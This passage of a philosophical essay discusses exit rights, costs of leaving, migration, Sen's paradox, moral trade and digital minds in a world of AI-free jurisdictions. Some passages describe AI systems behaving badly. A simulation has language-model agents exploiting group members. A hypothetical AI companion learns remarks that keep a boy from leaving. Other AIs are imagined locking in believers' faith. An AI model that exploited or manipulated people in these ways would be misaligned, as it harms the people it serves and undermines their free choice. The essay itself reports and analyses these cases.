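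The state also has options besides invading the community and giving its women only a legal right to leave. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (Zucker, 2022) argues that some scholars see only these two options because they overlook the state's own part in making these women vulnerable. For example, a wife whose residence permit depends on her marriage risks deportation if she leaves her husband. The government can change that rule without intervening in the community.

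### What a group may charge for leaving

Some costs of leaving are unavoidable. The political theorist Jacob Levy, whom Ben-Porath (2010) cites in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, thinks a culture people could leave at no cost would not be a culture. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the philosopher Brian Barry distinguishes three kinds of cost. *Intrinsic* costs come with the loss of membership itself, *associative* costs arise when members no longer want the leaver's company, and *external* costs go beyond both. Barry thinks groups may impose the first two, but the state should prevent external costs or see that the leaver gets compensation.

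| Kind of cost | Someone leaves a church | Someone leaves an AI-free jurisdiction | May the group impose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | She can no longer take communion | She no longer lives among people who do everything themselves | Yes |
| Associative | Her old friends stop inviting her to dinner | Her old friends stop writing to her | Yes |
| External | Her employer, a church member, fires her | The government keeps her savings | No |

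The distinction is harder to apply to the Hutterites, Christians who live in farming colonies and own everything in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled two lifelong members who had joined another church. They asked for a share of the property they had spent years helping to build up, but in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada refused, so they left with nothing. One judge dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church should not be able to make rules that take this freedom away.

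To the two men, losing everything they had worked for was a crushing external cost. But common ownership is part of the Hutterite faith, so the colony could call the loss intrinsic. It could add that members accept the terms when they choose baptism as adults, though this argument is weakened by the fact that a young man raised in a colony has no savings to live on if he refuses.

Payments to leavers need not ruin those who stay. Suppose a colony of 100 people has assets of $3 million, or $30,000 each. If ten leave with equal shares, the other 90 have $2.7 million, which is still $30,000 each. But the assets are mostly land, barns and machinery. A colony that has to sell a tenth of its fields to pay the leavers may no longer be able to run the farm properly, and this could push more people out. A smaller fixed sum, enough for a year's rent and some training, would meet the condition of money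 without treating the colony as a company with shareholders.

A fair procedure for expulsions might help too. In *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992), another dispute over expulsion from a colony, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the expelled men because the colony had not given proper notice. But the court has since limited this protection. It held unanimously that courts have no jurisdiction over whether a religious group treated a member fairly, as Macnab (2018) reports in *SCC says courts can't decide procedural fairness of religious organizations*. The case involved a Jehovah's Witness, an estate agent in Calgary, who said he lost clients when his congregation expelled him. Canadian courts can still step in if the member has a legal right at stake, such as a contract or property, but this exception helps least in a community where nobody owns anything.

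### Children who have seen only one way of life

Unlike adult Hutterites, children have not agreed to join their community, and what they learn may decide whether they can ever leave. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish and Mennonite fathers took their children out at 14 and 15, after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5.

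The Amish fathers believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation and their own. They did not object to reading, writing and arithmetic. But high school would take teenagers away from the community when they were supposed to learn farm work and prepare for baptism, and would teach them to value competition and worldly success. An expert on the Amish testified that compulsory high school could destroy their communities. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It found that with one or two fewer years of school, the children would still be able to support themselves and act as citizens.

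Justice William Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the court should have asked what the children wanted, according to LegalFly's summary of the case. One of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her father's objection to high school, but nobody had asked the other two. A girl who wanted to become a doctor, for example, would have lost that chance because of her father's beliefs.

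*Yoder* would be little help to people who reject AI for secular reasons. The court said that a way of life gets this protection only if it rests on religious belief. It said Henry David Thoreau would not have qualified, because he rejected the values of his time and withdrew to Walden Pond for reasons that were "philosophical and personal". A family that moved to the woods because it thought AI made life meaningless would be in the same position, so it would need its own jurisdiction, or at least a new law.

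Suppose such a family is raising a daughter in an AI-free jurisdiction, which she may leave at 18 for a place where everyone her age has worked with AI since early childhood. Her parents can fairly say that they gave her something too, such as the habit of working things out for herself, and that every upbringing rules out some options. She can reply that an Amish girl sees cars go past her farm, whereas she grew up behind a firewall that kept out even the news. To have a real choice, she needs to know about life elsewhere, but she doesn't need to have had an AI tutor at the age of six.

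Ben-Porath would leave the schooling of the abstainers' daughter largely alone and help her once she is an adult. Ben-Porath thinks exit rights are little more than nominal unless the society outside provides *entrance paths*, the kind of help with work, leisure and civic life that documented immigrants may receive. The example is the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect in the United States. Many of the "lost boys" who left it or whom its leader sent away became unemployed or abused drugs, and their fate may have discouraged others from leaving. The authorities also made a crude attempt at rescue, taking 439 children and young women from the sect's ranch in Texas, in some cases against the women's wishes. For the abstainers' daughter, an entrance path might be a year's lodging, a course in using AI and someone to call when she is lonely, none of which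 requires anyone to change what her parents taught her.

The opposite difficulty arises if an AI has been a boy's tutor and closest friend since he was three. At 18 he hears about an AI-free jurisdiction and feels no wish to go, or feels ill at the thought. The AI never forbade him to leave, but it may have learned which remarks made him stay and repeated them whenever he had doubts.

Here Kukathas's claim that the origin of preferences doesn't matter seems hardest to accept. The boy is much like the religious settlers in the *AI 2040* discussion, whose AIs would keep them from ever wanting to leave. Kukathas could still ask who would decide where education ends and manipulation begins, since the same official might next decide that the Amish manipulate their children. It may be better to require certain opportunities than to inspect people's beliefs. A jurisdiction might have to publish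 the instructions it gives to AI companions, let young people spend some months away from them, and allow people who have left to visit and talk. Amish Rumspringa, a time of greater freedom before baptism, is a little like this, although according to Econlib parents heavily monitor their daughters even then.

Adults can come to depend on an AI as well. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, complains that people who switch companies cannot take with them the months of conversation and correction that made their AI useful. Stanger wants this history to be as portable as a phone number, and thinks that people who cannot leave are subjects rather than citizens. By Barry's distinction, a company that keeps the history imposes an external cost. Portability would help someone who moved between two jurisdictions that allow AI, but someone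 who moved to an AI-free jurisdiction would have to give up the companion altogether, whatever the rules on data.

### Who moves and who cannot

For most people in the world, the biggest obstacle to leaving is getting admitted to another country. Most governments let their citizens leave, but few admit everyone who wants to come. Gallup's 2021 surveys found that about 16 percent of adults, or nearly 900 million people, would like to move permanently to another country. The United Nations counted only about 304 million people living outside their country of birth in 2024, less than 4 percent of the world's population.

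Even within a country, people move less than Tiebout's theory suggests. Roughly 20 percent of Americans moved house in 1985, and about 8 percent did in 2021. Most stayed in the same state, and people who move usually tell the Census Bureau they did so for housing, family or work.

Small sums can matter a great deal to very poor people. In an experiment that Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak published in 2014, poor families in rural Bangladesh received about $8.50, roughly the price of a bus ticket, if someone went to look for work in the hungry season before the harvest. The payment led 22 percent of the families to send someone who would not otherwise have gone, and these families ate noticeably better. Some sent a migrant again the next year without payment. Many had apparently stayed at home because they could not afford the risk, even though the move was worthwhile.

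In *Free to Move* (2020), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that people should "vote with their feet" much more. He thinks a ballot gives a person almost no power. The average chance that one vote decides an American presidential election is about 1 in 60 million, so voters have little reason to study the issues. Someone choosing where to live will get what they choose, and so has good reason to study the options. Somin's main historical example is the Great Migration, in which about six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970. Most were poor, many had little schooling, and Southern states had kept nearly all of them from voting, but they still learned that life was better in Chicago or Detroit.

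Somin's critics argue that people who move for a job get all of a place's laws along with it, so the move shows little about which laws they wanted. Somin answers that wages and rents depend partly on policy, so people can respond to good government without reading the laws. Critics also argue that a community has a right to choose its own members, which Somin largely rejects, and that those who cannot move are left with worse government once the ablest people have gone. Somin concedes that moving does little to protect things people cannot take with them, such as land.

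Family ties may be the hardest obstacle to remove. If parents divorce and only one wants to live without AI, their child cannot live full-time in both jurisdictions. A court will have to choose, and one parent will either give up the right to leave or see much less of the child. Someone who looks after a sick father faces a similar problem and may be unable to leave even if the common authority offers a free ticket.

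The Great Migration let millions of people escape legal segregation in the South, but it did not end segregation for those who stayed. Some Southern employers and officials made concessions because they feared losing workers, while others tried to stop the recruiters who came to hire them away. Legal segregation lasted through decades of departures, until protest, court rulings and federal laws ended it.

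### When leaving changes how a ruler behaves

Leaving can free a person from a bad ruler, and it can also make the ruler treat everyone better. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, study when the second effect occurs. In their model, people can live independently or join a group under a leader. Every group has the same fixed cost κ in each round, split equally among its members, so each person's share in a group of *m* people is κ/*m*. Ordinary members also lose ℓ by giving up control over their own affairs.

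The leader can exploit a member, which transfers *d* from the member to the leader each round. Nobody can leave until a term of *L* rounds is over. An exploited member then notices and leaves with probability α. After each round, the game continues with probability δ.

Bigger groups are cheaper for everyone, but the leader of a big group loses less when one person goes. If a group shrinks from *m* people to *m* − 1, the leader's own share of the cost rises by

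κ/(*m* − 1) − κ/*m* = κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)).

The threat of leaving therefore deters the leader only if

αδᴸκ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d*(1 − δᴸ).

The left side reflects what the leader can expect to lose after the term ends, and the right side reflects what the leader can gain by exploiting members before then. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and *L* = 5, and assume that exploited members always leave. Exploiting one member for a term is then worth 1.96 to the leader.

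| People in the group | What the leader can expect to lose if one member leaves for good | Does this deter exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.85 | Yes |
| 7 | 2.26 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.70 | No |
| 14 | 0.52 | No |
| 30 | 0.11 | No |

A group of two isn't worth joining, because each member saves 0.5 and gives up 0.6. With these numbers, a group needs three to seven people to be both worth joining and safe, so thirty people would need at least five groups.

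If members must commit for 20 rounds instead of five, the largest safe group falls from seven people to three. If exploited members notice and leave only a quarter of the time, it falls to four. The direction of these effects matters for real countries, though the number seven has no special meaning for them. Leaders can more safely mistreat people who find it hard to leave, which is Okin's worry in another form. Larger groups can still be safe if members leave together, or if the leader would also face punishment by auditors or courts, or a damaged reputation.

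The researchers then ran ten simulations of 20 terms, each with 30 AI agents using GPT-6 Luna, a small language model from OpenAI. In five, the agents began in one big group, and in the other five they began independently. Exploited agents always had to leave at the end of the term, though they might later get a chance to come back.

| Result | Began as one group | Began independently |
|---|---|---|
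| Terms with at least two groups of three to seven agents | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| How often members were being exploited, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from joining groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Separate groups appeared in all ten simulations, but they did not last. Groups grew to as many as 14 agents, leaders exploited members, members left, and new groups formed. Leaders took nearly all the benefit. Where the agents began in one group, leaders took more than the entire benefit, so members as a whole would have done better on their own.

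Members always left after exploitation, so it may seem odd that leaders went on doing it. The explanation seems to be that leaders could replace them. The researchers showed GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, 1,988 of the decisions about exploitation that Luna had faced as leader. Sol chose to exploit someone new in 41.8 percent of them, compared with 31.8 percent for Luna. In the 440 cases where only Sol did so, Luna's written reasons mostly concerned the higher costs it would pay after members left. Sol's mostly concerned the chance that others would soon take their places. (The researchers caution that these written reasons may not be what caused the decisions.)

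Exit therefore disciplines a ruler only if people's leaving causes the ruler a lasting loss. A popular city with a long queue of applicants can treat its residents badly for years, because newcomers will replace those who leave. The simulations probably exaggerate the problem, since agents could not warn one another about bad leaders, while real emigrants can talk to newspapers. The agents also had no way to vote a leader out. Because they were instructed to maximise their own payoff, the results don't show that language models would exploit people without such instructions.

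### Governments that do not need their residents

Advanced AI could reduce what rulers everywhere lose when people leave. Governments have usually needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a government that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil, which can neglect its people because its money doesn't come from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that states have served human interests partly because they depended on human labour, and may drift away from those interests once they no longer need that labour.

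Suppose a typical resident pays 20 in tax and receives services that cost the government 12. If she leaves, the government loses 8. Now suppose machines take over most work and her income falls, so she pays only 2 in tax while her services still cost 12. Her departure would then save the government 10, and officials might even welcome it.

But every other government would also lose 10 by admitting her, so she could easily get permission to leave and still have nowhere to go. *The Delegation Dilemma* gives a similar result. If AI revenue paid nine-tenths of a group's fixed cost and the other numbers stayed the same, the largest group that the threat of leaving could protect would fall from seven people to two.

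One reply is that oil has not ruined every country that found it. Norway was a strong democracy before its oil boom and still is. This is encouraging for countries that already have good institutions, but Norway's government has always needed its people's work and taxes. Another reply is that AI could make looking after people very cheap relative to a government's revenue. Services that cost 12 per resident are a heavy burden for a government with 20 per resident, but a tiny expense for one with 20,000, and even a slightly benevolent ruler would keep paying for them. But residents would then depend on the ruler's goodwill and could do little if they lost it.

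Residents don't need jobs to vote, so they could still use what Hirschman called voice. But votes have always had power partly because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replace both, a government has less to fear from ignoring an election.

The common authority could also make governments lose money again when residents leave. Suppose it taxed AI revenue everywhere and paid each jurisdiction 15 for every resident. The woman who pays 2 and costs 12 would then bring in a net 5 for whichever government she lived under, so her own would want to keep her and others would want to attract her. The jurisdictions with the most AI would owe most of this tax and would be the hardest to collect it from. The payment would also have to be larger for people who cost more to look after, or governments would compete only for the young and healthy.

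AI-free jurisdictions would still need people to grow food, teach and pay taxes, so their residents would keep the bargaining power that residents elsewhere had lost. But a ruler who suffers when people leave can stop them from leaving instead of governing better. About three million people had left East Germany by 1961, many of them young and skilled, and its government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in.

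## Objections to what other jurisdictions do inside their own borders

Some people would object to separate jurisdictions even if they could live where and how they liked. Suppose a woman in an AI-free jurisdiction learns that a place she will never visit is creating thousands of digital minds that may be conscious. Nothing crosses the border and her own life doesn't change, but she believes that these minds suffer and that their suffering makes the world worse.

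A *meddlesome preference* is a preference about what other people do in their own sphere. If such preferences count in the Pareto test, hardly any division of the world will pass, because somebody will disapprove of almost anything others do.

### Sen's proof

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), by the economist Amartya Sen, proves that no rule for ranking outcomes can always respect both unanimous preferences and even a very small sphere of private choice. Sen thought that some matters, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, should be yours to decide even if most of your neighbours have strong views about them. His example involved two people and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same conflict can arise over digital minds.

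In this invented example, Petra and Leo live in different jurisdictions, and each owns a computer that could run one digital mind. Petra thinks it is wrong to create such minds. She would hate to have one on her own computer, but she would hate one on Leo's even more, because she would at least treat hers kindly. Leo thinks digital minds are wonderful. He would like one himself, but he would rather Petra had one, because he is sure it would win her over.

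| Outcome | Petra | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| No digital minds | 0 | 0 |
| One on Petra's computer only | −1 | 2 |
| One on Leo's computer only | −2 | 1 |
| One on each | −3 | 3 |

Sen asks for a rule that meets three conditions. It must be able to pick a best outcome whatever people happen to prefer. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it must rank that outcome higher. And at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, such as a pair that differs only in something private. The rule fails for Petra and Leo as follows:

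1. "No digital minds" and "one on Petra's computer only" differ only in what Petra's computer does, so Petra has the final say. No minds ranks above one on Petra's.
2. "No digital minds" and "one on Leo's computer only" differ only in what Leo's computer does, so Leo has the final say. One on Leo's ranks above no minds.
3. Both of them prefer one on Petra's to one on Leo's, so one on Petra's ranks above one on Leo's.

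Having no minds therefore ranks above having one on Petra's computer, which ranks above having one on Leo's, which ranks above having none. The fourth outcome doesn't break this cycle, because Petra would have the final say over her own computer and would switch it off. Whichever outcome the rule picks, another ranks higher. A column on Econlib complains that the paradox "ties the liberal society in knots".

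The same thing can happen whichever outcomes people have the final say over. Suppose one person decides between *x* and *y* and ranks the outcomes *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, while another decides between *z* and *w* and ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The first person puts *x* above *y*, both put *y* above *z*, the second puts *z* above *w*, and both put *w* above *x*, so the combined ranking is circular. (For Petra and Leo, *x* and *w* are the same outcome.) If both people had the final say over the same pair, their decisions would conflict whenever they disagreed about it.

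This is awkward for the argument that separate jurisdictions leave everyone better off. If Petra and Leo each govern their own computer, she creates nothing and he creates a mind, so her payoff is −2 and his is 1. If she created a mind and he created nothing, her payoff would be −1 and his would be 2. Self-government leaves both of them worse off than they could be, but only because each cares so much about what the other does.

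Petra might say that Leo is keeping a prisoner, while Leo says he is running a program. Some theorists hoped that a theory of rights could ease the conflict by allowing people to describe the same act differently. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can still arise. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* also finds a version of the conflict in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom.

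### Limiting society's choices or ignoring meddlesome preferences

Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that Sen had misunderstood what rights do. He argued that rights limit the outcomes society may choose from rather than rank them. Once Petra has decided against a mind on her computer and Leo has decided in favour of one on his, only one outcome is left for society to choose from, so it has nothing to rank. The economist James Buchanan also argued that people choose only their own part of an outcome. Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* covers this long debate from the 1970s to the 1990s.

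Nozick's view suits jurisdictional pluralism, because it implies that Leo's computer is none of Petra's business. But it leaves Petra with a payoff of −2 and Leo with 1, when both would prefer the outcome that gives her −1 and him 2. A defender of pluralism who accepts this has to argue that people have a right to govern themselves even when everyone would be happier with something else. Petra and Leo could still exchange their rights by contract, with Petra running a mind and Leo agreeing not to. But someone would then have to inspect both computers and make sure that Petra kept doing something she thinks is wrong.

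The other way out is to keep the Pareto test and ignore meddlesome preferences. Petra would then lose 1 if her own computer ran a mind, Leo would gain 1 if his did, and nothing else would count. With one mind on Leo's computer, each of them has the best result available and the conflict disappears. (Theorists have also tried assuming that people don't have preferences of the troublesome kind, but Petra does have them.)

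This seems right if Petra objects to Leo's haircut or to what he does on the sabbath, but it is much harder to accept if she thinks he is hurting someone. In 1850 a Bostonian who hated slavery in Georgia had a preference about what other people did on their own land, and it would have been monstrous to dismiss it as meddling. One could ignore how the Bostonian felt and still count the interests of the enslaved people, which mattered far more. Similarly, Petra's distress may deserve little weight, but the digital mind's suffering would deserve a great deal. Anyone who calls her objection meddlesome must first decide whether Leo's act has a victim, which is what she and Leo disagree about.

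### Trading across moral views

People who object to one another's conduct can sometimes make a deal. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) discusses trade that is possible only because people have different moral views. For example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how the meat industry treats animals, and her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to help people in poor countries. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he would hardly miss meat, so he agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, Paul's change of diet brings several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about, and both think the world is better as a result.

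This can work even for people on opposite sides. Ord imagines two colleagues who are each about to give $1,000, one to a campaign for gun control and the other to a campaign against it. Since the gifts would largely cancel out, they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each sees the two gifts as worth a net $500 to their own side. They should still accept the deal if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign. Jurisdictions that spend heavily on lobbying the common authority for and against digital minds could save a lot of money in the same way.

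Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, which has two parts. The first, *factual trust*, is confidence that the other side is keeping the deal. Victoria can show Paul her receipts, and they could each put down a deposit that they would lose if they cheated. Checking is harder at a distance. Forethought gives the example of paying someone in the Andromeda galaxy to run one kind of digital mind, where the computers would probably look much the same from outside whatever they were running.

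*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul agrees to give up meat, he may have been about to do so anyway. He may not know himself, and no contract can settle it. Similarly, a government paid to keep its territory free of digital minds may never have planned to create any.

The possibility of payment can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might take up eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord expects this to reduce the gains from moral trade without making it harmful on balance, since people would stop making offers they thought made things worse.

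Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is more pessimistic, because one side can use threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. People with decent values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who will.

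Even rare threats could do enormous damage if carried out. If a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, then using 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats would do more harm than the other 99 percent could do good. A common authority could make threats illegal, but it would have to tell them apart from ordinary offers. When Leo asks Petra to pay him not to create a mind, he is offering to give something up if he really wanted the mind, and extorting money if he didn't. Forethought isn't sure that any legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

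### Goods that many people value a little

Trade between two people has a limited upside. If each owns a galaxy and wants as much as possible of a different thing, even a design that gave both nearly everything they wanted in both galaxies would only double what each gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a deal with far larger gains. A *moral public good* is something that many people value on moral grounds wherever it exists, such as the end of extreme poverty, but that each would rather let others pay for. Forethought credits the first account of this problem to Milton Friedman, who wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that he would benefit from the relief of poverty whoever paid for it.

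Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000, any galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 1, and other people's simulations at nothing. If everyone chooses simulations, each person gets 1,000. If everyone chooses civilisations, each person gets 1,000,000, which is a thousand times more, even though they are all as selfish as before.

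This works because so many people take part. With 100 owners, each would get only 100 from the shared good and would do better with a private project. A thousand owners would break even. A dictator who owned all million galaxies would value them at a billion as private projects and only a million as the shared good, so would fund none of it. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely.

But each owner has a reason not to contribute. Someone who keeps making simulations while the other 999,999 contribute to the shared good gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, which is 999 more than by contributing. If everyone reasons this way, everyone is back at 1,000. Forethought had hoped superintelligence would let people solve this by contract, but found it surprisingly difficult. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute.

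Governments deal with the problem by taxing people. Forethought therefore argues against fragmenting government so far that owners have total control of their resources, or that nobody can make millions of independent states contribute. It favors spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. It also proposes a nightwatchman on every probe, and suggests that the nightwatchman might collect the tax. Enforcement could be fairly lax, since a few tax dodgers would not endanger the universe.

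This is an argument for giving jurisdictional pluralism a common authority that does more than police borders and guarantee exit. It is a good argument where nearly everyone values what the authority would fund. But Leo's flourishing civilisations might consist of digital minds, and Petra would then have to pay for something she thinks is wrong. Forethought accepts that taxes make minorities pay for things they don't value, and that a coalition might fund something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

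The taxing authority also does not have to be universal. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01 and a unit of some universal good at 0.0001. A billion fellow nationals could contribute to the national good, and ten billion people could contribute to the universal one. If everyone contributes one unit, the nationalist gets 10 million from the national good and only 1 million from the universal one. The nationalist would therefore prefer a jurisdiction that taxes its own members over a common authority that taxes everyone.

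Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, imagine something between the two, with many levels of government, each covering a larger area and demanding less of its members than the level below. They expect democracies to keep providing public goods. A dictator can stay in power by paying off a few supporters, but a leader who needs half the voters will find it cheaper to provide something everyone can enjoy.

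The thousandfold gain also depends on *linear* preferences, meaning that people value the millionth galaxy as much as the first. Forethought thinks this is fairly plausible for very rich people, who will soon have satisfied all their other wants. But people today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their income to good causes, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If that continues, a deal that makes the shared good a million times cheaper won't make them spend more on it.

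Other preferences can reverse the case for spreading power. Suppose people badly want one galaxy for themselves and have no private use for a second. Someone who owned ten would give nine to the shared good, while ten people with one galaxy each would probably keep them all.

Forethought mentions one way to avoid free-riding without any authority, called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe is vast, it may contain huge numbers of beings who reason much as you do. Whether you fund the shared good or keep your resources for yourself, your decision is then evidence that they will choose the same. This could motivate even a dictator, but only one who treats such evidence as a reason to act, and decision theorists disagree about whether anyone should.

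### What to forbid everywhere

Trade and taxes will do little to help a victim who has no say in the deal. *AI 2040* relies on its universal rights, such as freedom from slavery and torture, to protect these victims. UmamiCuboid, a commenter on the scenario, thinks such laws are "nowhere near sufficient" and not very well defined.

Indoctrination is the clearest gap in a ban on slavery and torture, since a settlement's AIs could keep its members faithful without either. UmamiCuboid expects that people will by default use AI to lock in their beliefs, especially religious fundamentalists, whose communities often encourage them to avoid any situation that might lead them to question their faith.

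One reader defended live-and-let-live by pointing to the wars of religion, in which each side thought that a victory for the other would be a disaster, yet agreeing to leave one another alone worked better than most of the alternatives people had tried. UmamiCuboid also doubts that live-and-let-live has such a good record, and argues that the American withdrawal from Afghanistan was terrible for the country's women. Both seem to be right about their own examples, but the Afghan case is partly a failure of exit, because few Afghan women could simply leave.

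Goldstein and Salib are less worried about lock-in. They note that a leading argument for this risk assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed. They also think a group that shuts out argument usually falls behind groups that listen and learn. But separate jurisdictions would weaken both points. The common authority might be the first institution with that kind of power, and by protecting every settlement's property, it would allow closed communities to fall behind for a million years without losing anything they cared about.

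A ban on indoctrination would require someone to decide where education ends and indoctrination begins. One reader of *AI 2040* suggested the narrower rule that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some awareness of what they are giving up. Another proposed that people should always be warned about a course of action if they would certainly wish later that they had been. The second rule fails in the worst cases, because believers whose AI keeps their faith fixed will never wish they had been warned. It might be better if instructions to keep a faith fixed expired. An adult could ask an AI to protect their faith for, say, ten years, and would then have to spend some time without its help before asking again.

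Torture and slavery become hard to define once the possible victims include digital minds. If the common authority bans any computation that produces unpleasant experiences, it will ban minds that can feel boredom, grief or disappointment, which probably includes most minds worth creating. If it bans only treatment that a mind protests against, people can evade the ban by building minds that never protest. Inspectors also cannot rely on a mind's own reports, because its makers may have trained it to say it is happy. *AI 2040* would leave such questions to a superintelligence.

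Slavery raises the same difficulty, because designers can create minds that consent, like those in ELYSIUM. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that digital minds might willingly serve people, and even enjoy it, but that this might still be wrong.

One way to choose universal bans is to ask which wrongs a right to leave cannot remedy.

| Act | Could the person affected leave? | Case for a ban everywhere |
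|---|---|---|
| Adults living under strict religious rules that they chose | Yes | Weak |
| Teaching children only one doctrine | Not until they grow up | Good for a ban on hiding the alternatives, weaker for a ban on the teaching |
| An adult having an AI fix their beliefs | Yes, but they will never want to | Good for a time limit |
| Enslaving or torturing a human being | No | Very strong |
| Creating a digital mind that suffers | Not unless someone gives it a way out | Very strong, if anyone can detect the suffering |
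| Creating a digital mind that enjoys serving | It will never want to | Depends on whether service is bad for a mind that likes it |

A majority could also ban too much. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that a majority could forbid things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. If 60 percent of people shared Petra's view, they could ban digital minds everywhere, and Leo would have nowhere left to go. But requiring unanimous consent would let a jurisdiction that kept slaves veto a ban on slavery. A high threshold, such as three-quarters of all jurisdictions, would reduce both risks, though some minorities would still be outvoted.

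### Whether digital minds and future people count

Somebody also has to decide whose losses count in the Pareto test. In the past, groups often got their losses counted by demanding it. Forethought notes that much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty came when mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can do none of this, and people slaughter about 200 million a day. Digital minds might be far more intelligent than chickens and still be no better able to defend their interests, if their makers trained them not to complain.

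Even if everyone agrees that digital minds count, the test works badly when someone creates them. Suppose Leo creates a mind with a miserable life, worth −5 to the mind itself. If nobody creates the mind, it doesn't exist, so it is unclear what to compare the −5 with. If no comparison is possible, the mind is not worse off, and its misery doesn't count against the arrangement at all. Treating non-existence as 0 would mean that Leo has harmed the mind. But a mind with a life worth 5 would then be better off for existing, and Petra's jurisdiction would pass up an improvement every time it declined to create one.

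A common authority could forbid people to create miserable lives without requiring anyone to create happy ones. Philosophers have found this asymmetry hard to justify, but Petra and Leo could both accept it as a rule despite their disagreement.

Digital minds might also want a say. Goldstein and Salib think that AIs with goals of their own should have legal rights and duties, partly to give them a reason to behave well. Votes are a harder question, because AIs are easy to copy and their makers can shape their opinions. Suppose an AI-free jurisdiction and its neighbour each have 50 million people, and the neighbour also has a billion AIs. If every person and AI had one vote, the AI-free jurisdiction would have 4.5 percent of the votes in the common authority. If the AIs' combined votes were capped at a third of the total, its share would rise to a third. Goldstein and Salib suggest a cap of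 this kind, limits on how fast AIs may reproduce, or no vote for an AI that merely does what its owner wants.

Copying would also upset any equal division of resources. In the discussion of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a reader expected people to collect more shares by cloning themselves or by raising offspring they had secretly aligned with their own wishes. The reply was that the law could treat clones as part of one person, and could treat forcibly aligning one's offspring as a violation of their rights.

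People not yet born cannot vote or bargain either. Goldstein and Salib admit that markets give today's buyers and sellers little reason to care about future people. They expect longer lives to help somewhat, because someone who plans to be alive in a thousand years wants the world to be pleasant then. But such a person would still rather invest in things they can keep for themselves.

The Pareto test does little to protect future people because of what philosophers call the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a man born in an AI-free jurisdiction in 2090 dies at sixty of a disease that doctors elsewhere can cure. If his great-grandparents hadn't moved there, his grandparents and parents would probably never have met, and he would not have existed. So the move didn't make him worse off. By this reasoning, a separation could harm almost nobody born more than a generation or so after it, however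 badly their lives went.

It makes more sense to ask whether his life meets some standard that everyone is owed, whoever they turn out to be. For instance, he should have had decent care, known that a cure existed elsewhere, and been free to go and get it. It is harder to say whether the jurisdiction also owed him the cure at home, because its founders may have moved there to live without such medicine.

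## Compensation and lasting guarantees for those who would lose

Most of the people who would lose from a separation are already alive, so the winners could pay them. A separation passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if such a payment is possible, even if nobody makes it. To leave nobody worse off, somebody has to find the losers, measure what they lose, and keep paying them for as long as the loss lasts.

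### Finding the losers and measuring their losses

Suppose enthusiasts would gain 60 by bringing advanced AI to a region with ten villages. Five villages would mind a little and lose 2 each. The other five would lose 8 each, because their way of life depends on work that machines would take over. The losses total 50, so the enthusiasts could compensate every village in full and keep 10. But no outsider can tell which villages would lose 8.

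| What the authority pays | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each village's true loss | 50 | Nobody loses, but the authority would have to know the true losses |
| The average loss, 5 each | 50 | Five villages gain 3 each and five still lose 3 each |
| Whatever each village claims | 80 if all claim 8 | The enthusiasts would lose 20, so they drop the plan |
| A choice of 2 in cash or a place in an AI-free territory | 50 if each place costs 8 | Nobody loses |

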